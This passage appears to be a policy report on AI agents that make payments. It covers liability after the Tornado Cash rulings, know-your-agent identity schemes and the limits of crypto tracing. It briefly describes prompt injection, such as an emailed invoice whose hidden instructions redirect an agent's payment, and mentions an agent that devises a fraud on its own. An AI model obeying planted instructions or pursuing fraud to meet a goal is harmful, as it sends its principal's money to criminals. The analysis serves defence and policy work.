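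**A fraudster tricks the agent.** Suppose a stranger pays a firm $5,000 of stolen money, tells its agent that this was an overpayment, and asks it to forward $4,500 to another account. The stranger is laundering money, but the firm isn't, because nobody there knows or suspects that the money is stolen. If the bank calls to ask about the payment and the owner lets the agent continue, the firm will find it harder to claim that it suspected nothing. If the second account belongs to a blocked person, the firm breaches sanctions as soon as the agent forwards the money, even if nobody at the firm knows. The developer may face a negligence claim if it knew that such messages could fool the agent and did nothing about it.

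**Nobody can find the operator.** The agent might run in protected hardware, pay for its own server and use keys that nobody else holds. The operator may be liable in theory, but there is nobody to arrest or sue. The server's host is easier to find and can switch the server off. The host has probably done nothing wrong until someone tells it about a crime, but keeping the server running after that is risky. The developer is the other obvious target, and the best guide to whether developers are liable is a set of cases about a service that moved criminal money after its developers had given up control of part of its code.

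### What the Tornado Cash cases decided

Roman Storm and his co-founders, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, developed Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, in 2019. The pools that mixed users' coins were smart contracts that nobody could change, and the founders never held the coins. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) adds that holders of a separate token regularly voted on platform decisions, and that the founders could profit from owning the token.

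#### Sanctions on code

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, including its smart contract addresses, in August 2022 and alleged that it had helped criminals launder more than $7 billion. Prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at over $1 billion, so OFAC's figure probably includes legitimate deposits. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers.

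The sanctions statute lets OFAC block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the Fifth Circuit held that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude anyone else from using them. The court also held that they are neither contracts in the legal sense, because there is no second party to agree to anything, nor services, because services require human effort. It noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions, and left any change in the law to Congress.

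OFAC lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

#### The developers' criminal cases

The ruling did not protect the founders from prosecution. At Storm's trial in New York in 2025, prosecutors said the founders had kept running and promoting the service while knowing that criminals used it, and had made more than $12 million. The defence replied that Storm did not control the pools or profit from criminals' use of them, and had no agreement with any criminal. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that sides with developers, sets out both arguments.

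The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions. Mayer Brown infers that the jury rejected Storm's argument that he lacked control. That may be right, but juries don't explain their verdicts, and this one did not agree on two charges to which the same argument applied.

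Mayer Brown also advises developers to find out whether they need a licence. This is sensible, but a licence is no defence to the charge on which Storm was convicted. That part of the licensing statute covers moving funds the defendant knows to be criminal, so even the least serious charge against him depended on what he knew.

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. One of the judges called Tornado Cash "a tool intended for criminals", according to Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024). The court found, in a translation quoted by Blockworks, that Pertsev "consciously accepted the significant chance" that people would deposit ether obtained through crime. Acceptance of that risk is easier to prove than knowledge of a particular crime.

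In DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, instead says the court treated the code as the criminal and then held its author responsible, which De Boer likens to blaming a carmaker for a getaway car. That summary leaves out the finding about what Pertsev himself accepted. De Boer also objects that if nobody can change the code, its author could be responsible forever for what strangers do with it, which seems a stronger argument.

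| Case | Result so far | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' challenge to the sanctions | The appeals court ruled against OFAC | OFAC has lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash |
| Storm, United States | Conviction on one charge, no verdict on two | No ruling known on the acquittal motion; retrial on the other two charges due on 26 April 2027 |
| Pertsev, Netherlands | Conviction for laundering, 64 months | Appeal pending; no hearing date known |
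| Semenov, United States | Charges, but no trial | No trial known |

Storm's remaining conviction is not secure. The judge has said that its stability is "very much in play", and she heard arguments on the acquittal motion in April 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in August, when she set the retrial date. Willkie (2025) notes that OFAC had also sanctioned Semenov personally, which it can do regardless of the code's legal status.

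Congress has not settled the matter either. The House passed the CLARITY Act, a crypto bill, in July 2025, and a bipartisan bill to protect developers followed in February 2026. The Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act in September, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

### How far the rulings carry over to agents

Most agents differ from the Tornado Cash pools because someone can change their instructions, cancel their credentials or switch off their server. Levin and colleagues note that the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to smart contracts that people can change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says the reasoning would not seem to apply where a group keeps some control over its service. It probably would not cover even Dogariu and Pouwelse's self-copying servers, since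 whoever runs their code repository can change them all.

The ruling fits better if an agent launches an unchangeable smart contract, like the one in the pyramid scheme. OFAC would struggle to block such a contract, but it could still list any foreign person behind the scheme and block that person's money. The court also took the view that services require human effort, so if an agent with no operator sold money laundering to strangers, a defendant could argue that nobody was providing a service.

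The criminal cases suggest that a developer's profit matters mostly in combination with knowledge and continued involvement. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to pay part of their surplus to the developer. A developer who keeps collecting that money after learning that the agent earns it from fraud is closer to the prosecution's description of Storm than a developer who published free code years ago and had no further involvement. Running the service is riskier still. In September 2026, another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

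Whenever stolen money went through the mixer Tornado Cash, a person had stolen it and wanted to hide it, and the trials were about whether the developers shared in that person's guilt. But if an agent devises a fraud by itself, there may be no guilty user for the developer to have helped. A final ruling against Storm or Pertsev would therefore not settle the "grow this balance" case.

### Who pays when a fraudster tricks the agent

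Somebody has to bear the loss even if nobody on the paying side has committed a crime. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026, considers a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account without the owner ever seeing the payment.

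This case is hypothetical, but AI assistants have already directed people to fraudsters. RUSI reports that in June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT's shopping answers included copycat websites of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley. Any customer who bought from one made the payment themselves, so the usual refund rules were easier to apply than if an agent had paid.

In the invoice case, UK law offers two possible routes to a refund, and neither clearly works:

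- **Unauthorised payments.** Banks must refund a payment to which the customer did not consent. But customers can consent in advance, and the bank can argue that this owner did so by giving the agent authority to pay invoices.
- **Authorised push payment fraud.** Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses whom fraudsters trick into sending money. But the rules describe deceiving a "consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

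RUSI notes that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than authority to choose whom to pay. If the owner gave only the narrower authority, the payment looks unauthorised. If the owner told the agent to deal with the invoices, the bank has the better argument that the payment was authorised.

Under the scheme for authorised fraud, a bank can deduct up to £100 from a claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. In this example, the owner would get back at least £800 of the £900 invoice, half from each bank. If the agent had paid in stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet, neither route would have been available.

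There are reasonable arguments for making the owner, the bank or the developer bear the loss. The owner chose the agent and set its limits. The bank could have questioned a new account number. The developer is best able to make the agent ignore hidden text, but may be a small firm abroad or an open-source project with no company behind it. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), notes from a meeting in June, records a worry that regulators will burden the banks because they are the only businesses regulators can reach. Participants also expected lawsuits over agents that run up large costs while pursuing a legitimate goal. They also discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. The UK Treasury has signalled that its forthcoming payments rules will address agents.

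### Four proposals

Making deployers strictly liable would cover the "grow this balance" case. Victims of the pyramid scheme could recover their losses from whoever deployed the agent, without proving what that person knew. The deployer chooses the task and the budget, and usually takes the profit. But a careful deployer would pay as much as a reckless one, which could discourage small firms from using agents for harmless work. OFAC partly addresses this by adjusting its civil penalties for fault and cooperation. Strict liability also doesn't help when nobody can find the deployer.

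If every agent had to have a registered operator, victims would know whom to sue, and a court would know whom to order to stop the agent. Honest businesses would probably comply, but a criminal could run an unregistered agent or pay someone else to register one. The rule would therefore depend on hosts, shops or payment companies refusing unregistered agents. Some roundtable participants thought shops would in practice decide which agents can buy from them, though this would give large shops considerable power.

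Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the deployer had no money, and insurers could charge more for agents that are easy to trick. Participants at the roundtable suggested insurance and staking for higher-value transactions. In staking, an agent's backers lock up money in advance and lose it if the agent misbehaves. The main difficulty with insurance is pricing, because insurers have little claims history to tell risky agents from safe ones. If an agent makes 1,000 payments of $500 a year, its expected annual loss is $50 if it loses one payment in 10,000 to fraud, but $5,000 if it loses one in 100. Insurance policies also often exclude deliberate crime and regulatory fines.

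Legal personality would be the most far-reaching option, because it would let an agent own assets, make contracts and be sued. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, and many AI and legal experts objected. The main benefit of legal personality is that a victim could claim against the agent's own money even if its principal had disappeared. The main objection is that it could protect the people who profit from the agent. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs test started with $300 each. If the strangers had paid the $12,431 that Qwen invoiced and the agent had spent it, its starting funds would have covered about 2% of their claims.

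Lawmakers could require the agent to hold more money, but that would amount to compulsory insurance. A principal can already run an agent through a limited company, which has its own assets and can be a defendant. A new legal status would mainly allow a company with no people behind it, which investigators seem to have little reason to want.

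## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

A court can hold a principal liable only if someone can find out who the principal is. "Know your agent" proposals would have an agent prove this before it pays, along with some facts about itself. The phrase imitates "know your customer", but it covers four questions that need different evidence:

1. Which software is acting?
2. Who is its principal?
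3. What may it do?
4. Is it still running as its principal approved?

Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. A seller can know that a reputable company authorised a purchase without knowing what software made it. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the first three answers may stay the same while the fourth changes. This can also happen without an attacker. Lobstar Wilde's crash changed its memory of what it owned, but not its owner, wallet or permissions.

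GLEIF, the foundation behind legal entity identifiers (standard codes for companies), describes an agent in its working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) as an assembly of models, tools, data and policies, often with smaller agents inside it. Any of these can change from week to week, which makes the agent hard to identify. GLEIF therefore thinks it is more practical, for now, to establish who controls an agent and what it is allowed to do than to give every agent a permanent identity. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion, because its codes would identify the companies. For financial crime, though, it is probably right, since investigators need a person or company to question.

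More than one party can be behind an agent. At a workshop that GLEIF helped run, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counted five parties with separate obligations in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud host, the payment start-up and the bank.

### Mandates that the principal signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It centres on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised. Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes if the price drops below $100, and won't be there to approve the purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the sale would go roughly like this:

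1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. Both include a public key that lets others recognise the agent's signature.
2. A trusted screen, such as a wallet app that no language model controls, shows the terms to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates.
3. The agent finds the shoes at $95, and the shop signs a record of the basket and the price.
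4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that basket.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate against the user's conditions and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the purchase mandate, its payment processor checks that the token is for this basket, and both return signed receipts.

The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so every check has to run in ordinary code rather than in a language model. The shop sees the basket and the user's conditions that apply to it. The payment companies get a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed record, which ties the payment to the basket without listing its contents. The protocol requires a type of signature with a random element so that a payment company can't identify the basket by hashing every likely one until it finds a match.

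Mandates answer the third question well but the second only in part. A signature proves that whoever holds a key approved the purchase, but someone must already have checked whose key it is. In the protocol's examples, this check is assumed to have happened. The shop may instead rely on a list of trusted agent providers. Then the provider signs for the user with its own key, and the shop has to trust the provider. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, adds that the protocol does not attest to the agent's identity.

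To limit misuse, the protocol recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Its main specification doesn't describe how to cancel one early, although the company that holds the card details could presumably refuse to issue a token. Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, described adoption in late July 2026 as "early pilots".

### Requests that an agent signs for card networks

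Card networks start with an advantage because a bank has already identified the cardholder. To identify the agent, the network registers it and gives it a way to sign its requests, so that a shop can tell it from an unknown bot. The network also issues a card token, and the bank approves or declines the payment as usual. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, according to Eco, the signature is sent in the headers of the agent's web requests, where a browser normally describes itself.

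Mastercard issues a separate token to each agent. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes first live agentic transaction in Singapore with DBS and UOB* describes an agent that used one to book a ride to Changi Airport. Mastercard recorded the customer's consent before the purchase went through. If the customer was approving this particular ride, the agent was not an autonomous financial agent as this report uses the term.

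These schemes identify a registered agent, though probably not the exact model and instructions it is running on a given day. The bank knows the principal, and the bank or network can cancel the token without cancelling the card. This is the only one of the four designs in regular commercial use. GLEIF reports that both networks have processed live agent payments since December 2025. But the schemes don't cover an agent that pays in stablecoins from its own wallet, because it doesn't need a card network's approval.

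### Credentials that lead back to a company

GLEIF proposes a chain of digital credentials that would work with any payment method. Its main example is a company's treasury agent:

1. The company obtains a legal entity identifier and a signed digital version of it.
2. A finance director receives a credential that confirms their role at the company.
3. The director issues a mandate to the agent, stating the permitted actions, limits, payees and dates.
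4. The agent sends a payment instruction to a payment company, with the whole chain attached.
5. The payment company verifies each link, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, checks that the payment fits it, and pays.

The agent never holds the company's banking password. The payment company learns the names of the company and the officer, so this is the fullest answer to the second question.

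The director can revoke the mandate at any time, but checkers have to look up whether that has happened. A checker can verify a four-link chain in about a millisecond if it has recent records stored on its own computer, but it needs several seconds to fetch everything afresh. GLEIF estimates that US consumers make 28 million card payments a day for rides, groceries and similar purchases. Verifying them all with stored records would take less than one server running all day, while fresh lookups would take thousands of servers. For a million agents each making 10,000 tiny payments a day, GLEIF expects verification to cost about as much as the payments, or more. Checkers will therefore rely on stored records, and some will accept a mandate that the director has just revoked.

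No one has deployed the agent part of this chain. GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's technical format, and payment companies have no standard way to check it.

### Registries on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a set of public registries on Ethereum for agents that have never dealt with each other. In Ethereum's later version of *ERC-8004*, registering an agent creates an NFT that points to a file with the agent's name, services and perhaps wallet addresses. Customers can then score the agent from 0 to 100 in a second public registry. A third records the results of optional checks on the agent's work, such as repeating the job or verifying a proof from protected hardware.

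Registration involves no check of the owner's identity. The owner can also transfer the NFT, so a fraudster could buy an agent that has spent a year earning good reviews. The standard includes a warning that fake customers can inflate an agent's reputation. Customers may attach proof of an x402 payment to a review, but an operator can pay itself from a second wallet, and Ling and colleagues found a great deal of x402 money moving between wallets with the same operator.

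No authority can remove an agent from the registry, and the blockchain records are permanent. RNWY, which sells an additional trust service for the registry, reports in *ERC-8004* that there were more than 24,000 registrations in the first week on Ethereum's main network. This is evidence of interest more than of use, since one person can register any number of agents.

| | Signed mandates | Card networks | Company credentials | On-chain registry |
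|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The user, or a trusted agent provider | The card network | An officer of the company | Anyone, for their own agent |
| Who checks it | Shop and payment companies | Shop, network and bank | Payment company or seller | Anyone who chooses to |
| What it reveals | Basket to the shop, payment authority to the payment side | The agent to the shop, the cardholder to the bank | Company, officer and limits | Whatever the owner publishes, plus reviews |
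| How it ends | Expiry | Bank or network cancels the token | Officer revokes it | Owner can edit or transfer it; no one can strike it off |
| Use by late 2026 | Early pilots | Live payments | Proposal | Many registrations, unclear use |
| Which software? | Only a key | A registered agent | Only a key | A registry entry |
| Who is the principal? | Depends on earlier enrolment | The bank knows | Yes | Not necessarily |
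| What may it do? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Still as approved? | No | No | Not yet | Partly, if someone runs an optional check |

### A data budget and a second agent

Suppose the research firm from the sanctions example lets its agent spend $2,000 a month on data. The finance director signs a mandate of the kind GLEIF proposes, limited to data purchases and valid until the end of the year. The agent needs shipping records it can't find on its own, so it hires a specialist agent run by another company and passes on authority to spend $400. The specialist then orders a $150 dataset.

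If everyone involved supported the system, and the mandate allowed the agent to delegate, the data seller could verify that:

- the research firm is a registered company
- its finance director signed the first agent's mandate
- the mandate covers data, and nobody had revoked it when the seller last looked
- the first agent passed $400 of authority to the second agent's key
- that key signed this $150 order

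This is much more than a seller learns from a wallet address, but it doesn't show whether the firm's $2,000 limit has been used up. The first agent could authorize ten specialists to spend $400 each, $4,000 in all, and every seller would see a valid chain. GLEIF distinguishes a mandate's fixed terms from its state, such as how much of the limit remains, and notes that no single intermediary tracks the state on open payment systems. If the firm paid by card, its bank could track it. A smart-contract account could also enforce the $2,000 limit on payments made through it.

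Delegation is also unsettled in all of these designs. GLEIF has not decided whether an agent may pass its mandate to another agent or whether each agent needs a mandate from a person. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents. Its open mandates also suit a monthly budget poorly, because an agent may reuse one only if the previous attempt was rejected. A buyer of 50 datasets would seem to need 50 approvals or an extension to the protocol.

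The chain to the research firm breaks most easily if the first agent pays the specialist $400 in stablecoins and the specialist buys the data from its own wallet. This is as proper as a builder buying timber without telling the merchant whose house it is for. The seller sees only the specialist, and perhaps the company that runs it. An investigator could trace the $400 back to the research firm's wallet, but the seller has no credential that leads there.

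The check can also fail because the seller's records are out of date. If the director revokes the mandate at noon and the seller updates its records at nine each morning, the seller will accept orders under it for another 21 hours. The specialist's operator might also switch to a cheaper model, or an attacker might plant instructions in a file the specialist reads, and the specialist would still sign orders with the same key. GLEIF lists this as an unsolved problem, because a checker cannot yet confirm that an agent is running in its authorised configuration at the moment it acts.

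Finally, the research firm might be a front. The seller can confirm its registration and the director's role and still not know who owns it.

### What officials and standards bodies have proposed

In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe wrote that regulators need to consider moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, under which financial bots would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. They credit the idea to the World Economic Forum. Their note appeared in an International Monetary Fund series, but it presents their own views and is not meant to prescribe policy, so it isn't an IMF recommendation. They don't specify which legal entity an agent should be linked to. For a company's agent, the natural choice is the company, but a consumer's shopping agent acts for a person, and the nearest legal entity might be the developer or the bank.

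Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, went into more detail in Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, published on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Circle, Visa and Mastercard, helped develop it. One component would confirm what an agent is and what it may do, another would store the rules that apply to it, and a third would check its proposed actions before they take effect. Charltons Quantum explains that an agent would be unable to act outside its mandate, not merely forbidden to. The system would also record each proposed action, check and decision.

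This design deals mainly with what an agent may do, so it could catch a hijacked agent that tried to exceed its limits but would miss one that stayed within them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, although PYMNTS describes the central bank as asking banks to make these checks. Pilots and sandbox tests are to follow, according to MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026).

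In the United States, technology and payment companies are working on standards through the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passkeys. In April it announced a working group on how agents authenticate themselves and a second effort on agent payments that starts from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that without common standards each company will build its own incompatible system. The alliance cannot require anyone to use its standards.

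A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, focuses more on the first question. According to GLEIF's summary of the draft, agents should have their own identities and credentials, separate from those of their users and devices.

### If criminals don't enrol

Critics of know-your-agent schemes most often object that criminals will stay out of them. Supporters usually reply that sellers and off-ramps could turn away any agent without a credential, which would leave criminals' agents with nowhere to spend or cash out.

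Agent credentials would change little at off-ramps, where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money. A launderer can send a mule to a licensed exchange to open an account as a person, without mentioning an agent. Exchanges that skip identity checks today are unlikely to require agent credentials.

Identity checks by sellers are more promising, but a shop can refuse unidentified agents only if it can tell agents from people. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and its principal's password may look like any other customer. Services built for software can avoid this problem by demanding a credential from every buyer, but they have little incentive to do so. They generally have no duty to check, they would lose some sales, and checks are expensive compared with a purchase such as a one-cent forecast.

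A company that rents out servers for $100 a month can more easily afford to check who its customers are, and agents need servers more than they need forecasts. A rule aimed at hosts and model providers would therefore do more than one aimed at all sellers. It would still need very wide coverage, since an agent refused by 19 hosts out of 20 can rent from the twentieth. Refusals might raise such agents' costs and limit their number, but wouldn't eliminate them.

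Whether a missing credential is suspicious depends on how many honest agents have one. Take an invented population of 10,000 agents, of which 100 belong to criminals and none of those 100 has enrolled:

| Honest agents enrolled | Honest agents without a credential | Criminals' share of agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | About 1% |
| 90% | 990 | About 9% |
| 99% | 99 | About 50% |

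Most schemes are still in pilots, so current conditions are closer to the first row. A seller who turned away every unidentified agent would mostly turn away honest customers. The example also makes the schemes look more effective than they would be, because some criminals would enrol through front companies, and their agents would then look more trustworthy than an honest hobbyist's.

### Lent and stolen credentials

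A money mule could lend a verified agent as easily as a bank account. The credential would be genuine, and the mule would be the principal on record. Investigators would at least have a name, but the mule may know very little about who gave the agent its instructions.

A signed identity can show which agent made a payment, but not whether a thief was controlling that agent. AP2 ties each open mandate to a particular agent's key, so a thief who copies only the mandate can't use it. But a thief who controls the agent can use the mandate, because the agent will sign whatever the thief wants. In the AIxbt theft, the attacker reportedly got in through the agent's dashboard. A signed identity would have correctly confirmed that the payment came from AIxbt. Keeping the key in protected hardware makes it hard to copy but does not stop an intruder from giving the agent orders.

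Narrow mandates limit the damage more reliably. Someone who hijacks the research firm's agent on the first of the month could spend $2,000 under a monthly mandate, but only $150 under a mandate for one dataset. However, narrow mandates require more approvals from the firm, and at some point the agent is no longer autonomous.

### False people behind genuine signatures

Every chain of credentials starts with an identity check on a person or a company. If that check accepts a false identity, every later signature can be cryptographically valid without identifying who is behind the agent.

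A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a stolen identity number with a made-up name and a new address. Victims may not notice the fraud, because no real person matches the whole identity. Deepfakes help the fraudster pass the next check, when a bank asks for a selfie or a short video. The fraudster can show the deepfake to the camera on a screen, or feed it straight into the app.

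Automation makes even a good check less reliable. If a face check wrongly accepts one fake in 1,000, a program that submits 10,000 invented people would open about ten accounts on average. Each account could then authorise as many agents as the rules allow, so ten invented people might be listed as the verified principals of thousands of agents.

Banks can respond by limiting attempts from each device, comparing new photographs with earlier ones, checking documents against the issuer's records and repeating checks after an account opens. Schemes could also cap how many agents a newly verified person may authorise. Company credentials are somewhat harder to fake because they involve a registry, an officer and a credential issuer. But a criminal can obtain genuine credentials by registering a shell company and paying someone to be its director.

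### Privacy, and proving only what is needed

People can buy a newspaper with cash without identifying themselves. If every agent had to name its principal for every purchase, sellers could build a record of what people read, where they travel and which illnesses they look up. GLEIF notes that a lender's searches of credit bureaus, company registers and sanctions lists can also reveal which deals it is considering. Anyone could see the payments for those searches on a public blockchain, and an agent that buys data piece by piece makes far more payments than one with an annual subscription.

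A principal can avoid some of this by disclosing only part of a credential. The issuer computes a separate code for each fact in the credential, mixing in a random number each time, and signs the list of codes. The agent reveals only the facts a seller needs, along with their random numbers, and the seller recomputes those codes and compares them with the signed list. AP2's mandates use this kind of format. A zero-knowledge proof discloses even less, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The research firm's agent could prove that its limit covers a $150 dataset without revealing that the limit is $2,000.

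In principle, the agent could also prove that a verified company is behind it without naming the company. The seller would then have some assurance about the buyer but could not check its name against a sanctions list. The seller could ask for proof that the company was not on that day's list, but it would be relying on whoever did the check, and under the 50 Percent Rule that party would also have to know who owns the company. If the agent used the same key everywhere, sellers who shared records could link its purchases and perhaps identify the company, so the agent would need a different key or credential for each seller.

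Investigators will sometimes have good reason to learn who is behind an agent. GLEIF describes a planned feature of zERC20, a system for private crypto transfers, that would let its operator give investigators a "view key" after a legally binding request. The key would reveal one account's history without the holder's consent and leave other accounts private. This would protect ordinary users' privacy better than naming everyone in advance. But users would have to trust the operator, since anyone who hacked or coerced it might also be able to read their histories.

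## What tracing can and cannot show

If an agent pays from its own wallet and presents no credential, investigators have to start with the payment on the public ledger and work back to a person.

### From an address to a name

Tracing usually takes four steps:

1. Group the addresses that one person or company seems to control.
2. Label the groups that belong to known services, such as exchanges, mixers or drug markets.
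3. Follow the money until it reaches a labelled group.
4. Ask that service, usually with a subpoena or other legal order, for the customer's name.

Grouping addresses by owner works best in bitcoin. A bitcoin wallet holds separate pieces of different sizes, like banknotes, and a large payment may have to combine several of them. Each piece needs a signature from the key that controls it. Analysts assume that one owner has all the keys behind such a payment, because people rarely share keys. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) calls this co-spend method the safest and most effective way of grouping addresses, but also explains that it fails when several people build one transaction together for privacy, because tracing software then merges them into a single owner. If ten people with 50 addresses each did this, they would look like one person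 with 500.

Another method is to identify the change from a payment. The payer has to spend a whole piece, so someone who pays 3 coins from a piece of 10 sends about 7 back to an address of their own, often a new one. An analyst who can tell the change from the payment can follow the same owner through a long series of purchases. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) notes that researchers had few confirmed examples of change to test against, so many proposed new methods without measuring how accurate those methods were. Tracing companies may have better data, but they rarely share it.

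Neither method is much use on the networks where agents make most of their payments. Ethereum and Base keep a running balance for each address, and an ordinary transfer there has one sender and no change. Analysts instead look for addresses funded from the same source, as Ling and colleagues did with x402 wallets. One clue is who supplied the ether for a new wallet's network fees, but FATF reports that some services now obscure this. x402 removes this clue as a side effect, because the facilitator pays the fee.

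The labels come from seized servers, leaks, court documents and test purchases that investigators make to see where their money goes. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) describes labels from two sources that give the same exchange different names. Software that doesn't match the two names could count one business as two.

The last step depends on the exchange having checked its customer's identity. Investigators then get that customer's name, but the customer may be a money mule. If an honest principal bought coins there for an agent, investigators get the principal's name, which is more than they would have learned from the agent's wallet.

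### Error rates, in court and in research

The 2024 trial of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog, depended partly on whether this kind of evidence is reliable. Prosecution experts used Reactor, tracing software from Chainalysis, to connect more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), the defence objected that Reactor had no known error rate and that nobody had peer-reviewed it. Both objections were correct, but the judge let the jury hear the evidence.

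The judge relied on several kinds of corroboration. An FBI analyst testified that records from exchanges regularly matched Reactor's groups. Investigators had sent undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog, and tracing them by hand gave the same result as the software. A cooperating defendant's review of a set of grouped addresses gave an accuracy of 99.9146%. That figure seems to cover only addresses already in a group, so it is little help in judging how many Reactor missed.

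Fortune (2024) reports that the defence called on Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a rival tracing company that Mastercard had bought. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis The Theranos of Blockchain Forensics*, which is hostile to Chainalysis, reports that Still found a discrepancy of roughly 64% in the method that groups addresses by their behaviour. The discrepancy is between two companies' results, and either could be wrong, so it isn't an error rate. Still's stronger point is that two stricter methods, with false discovery rates of 0.62% and 0.02%, found no link between Sterlingov's transactions and Bitcoin Fog. But strict methods avoid false links partly by missing real ones, and Sterlingov himself acknowledged in testimony before the trial that Reactor had correctly linked his accounts to the mixer.

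The jury convicted Sterlingov partly on forum posts, internet addresses and material found in his possession. Law360 reports that the appeals court found the forensic evidence reliable enough when it upheld the conviction in September 2026. The rulings allow such evidence without setting an error rate for it, and a weaker case with no forum posts might end differently.

Better numbers come from *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025), which compared Chainalysis's attribution with records that police seized from three criminal services (the mixer BestMixer and the drug markets Hansa and Wall Street Market). It found lower bounds on accuracy ranging from 24.54% to 94.85%, with less than 0.5% false positives. If the software connects an address to one of these services, it is therefore probably right, but failing to find a connection may be very weak evidence that none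 exists. A Chainalysis witness at Sterlingov's trial similarly said that Reactor tends to leave addresses out when their attribution is uncertain.

However, all three services had closed by 2019, and coverage changed over time even for them. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found it hard to generalise once they added a second company's data. Their results may be a poor guide to stablecoin payments on Base in 2026.

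### Forty stolen coins in a wallet of a hundred

Even perfect labels don't show how much of a payment is stolen when the wallet holds both stolen and clean money. For example, if a wallet receives 40 stolen coins, then 60 clean ones, and sends out 50, anywhere from 0 to 40 of those 50 could be stolen.

| Rule | Tainted coins among the 50 sent | Tainted coins among the 50 left |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest: any mixture is wholly tainted | 50 | 50 |
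| Proportional: every coin is 40% tainted | 20 | 20 |
| First in, first out | 40 | 0 |

Under the strictest rule, 40 stolen coins have become 100 tainted ones, and the number keeps growing as they mix with more clean money. The proportional rule keeps the total at 40 but spreads it across more coins with each mixing. First in, first out also keeps the total at 40, but which coins count as stolen depends on the order in which they arrived. If the clean coins had come first, none of the 50 would count as stolen.

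Investigation cannot settle which answer is true, because there is no fact about which coins left a running balance. The rules are conventions. Courts faced the same problem with bank accounts long before crypto, and English courts have used first in, first out since an 1816 case, though they depart from it when the result would be unfair.

The choice of tracing rule determines who bears the loss. If the 50 coins arrive at an exchange, it might have to treat all 50 as suspect under the strictest rule, 20 under the proportional rule, or 40 under first in, first out. The theft victim's claim against them would vary in the same way. Agents could widen these differences by splitting money among many sellers. Suppose an agent spends the 50 coins buying the same thing from 5,000 sellers, paying each 0.01. The strictest rule taints all 5,000 payments. The proportional rule treats each payment as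 40% tainted. First in, first out taints the first 4,000 payments completely and clears the last 1,000.

This problem does not always arise with bitcoin. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pieces in a bitcoin wallet stay separate, whereas a stablecoin unit becomes indistinguishable from the others as soon as it enters a wallet. If the 60 clean coins arrived in bitcoin as one piece, the owner could pay the 50 from that piece alone, and an investigator would not need a rule. With a stablecoin wallet, the kind agents mostly use, the investigator needs a rule from the first mixture onwards.

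### Scoring coins by their history

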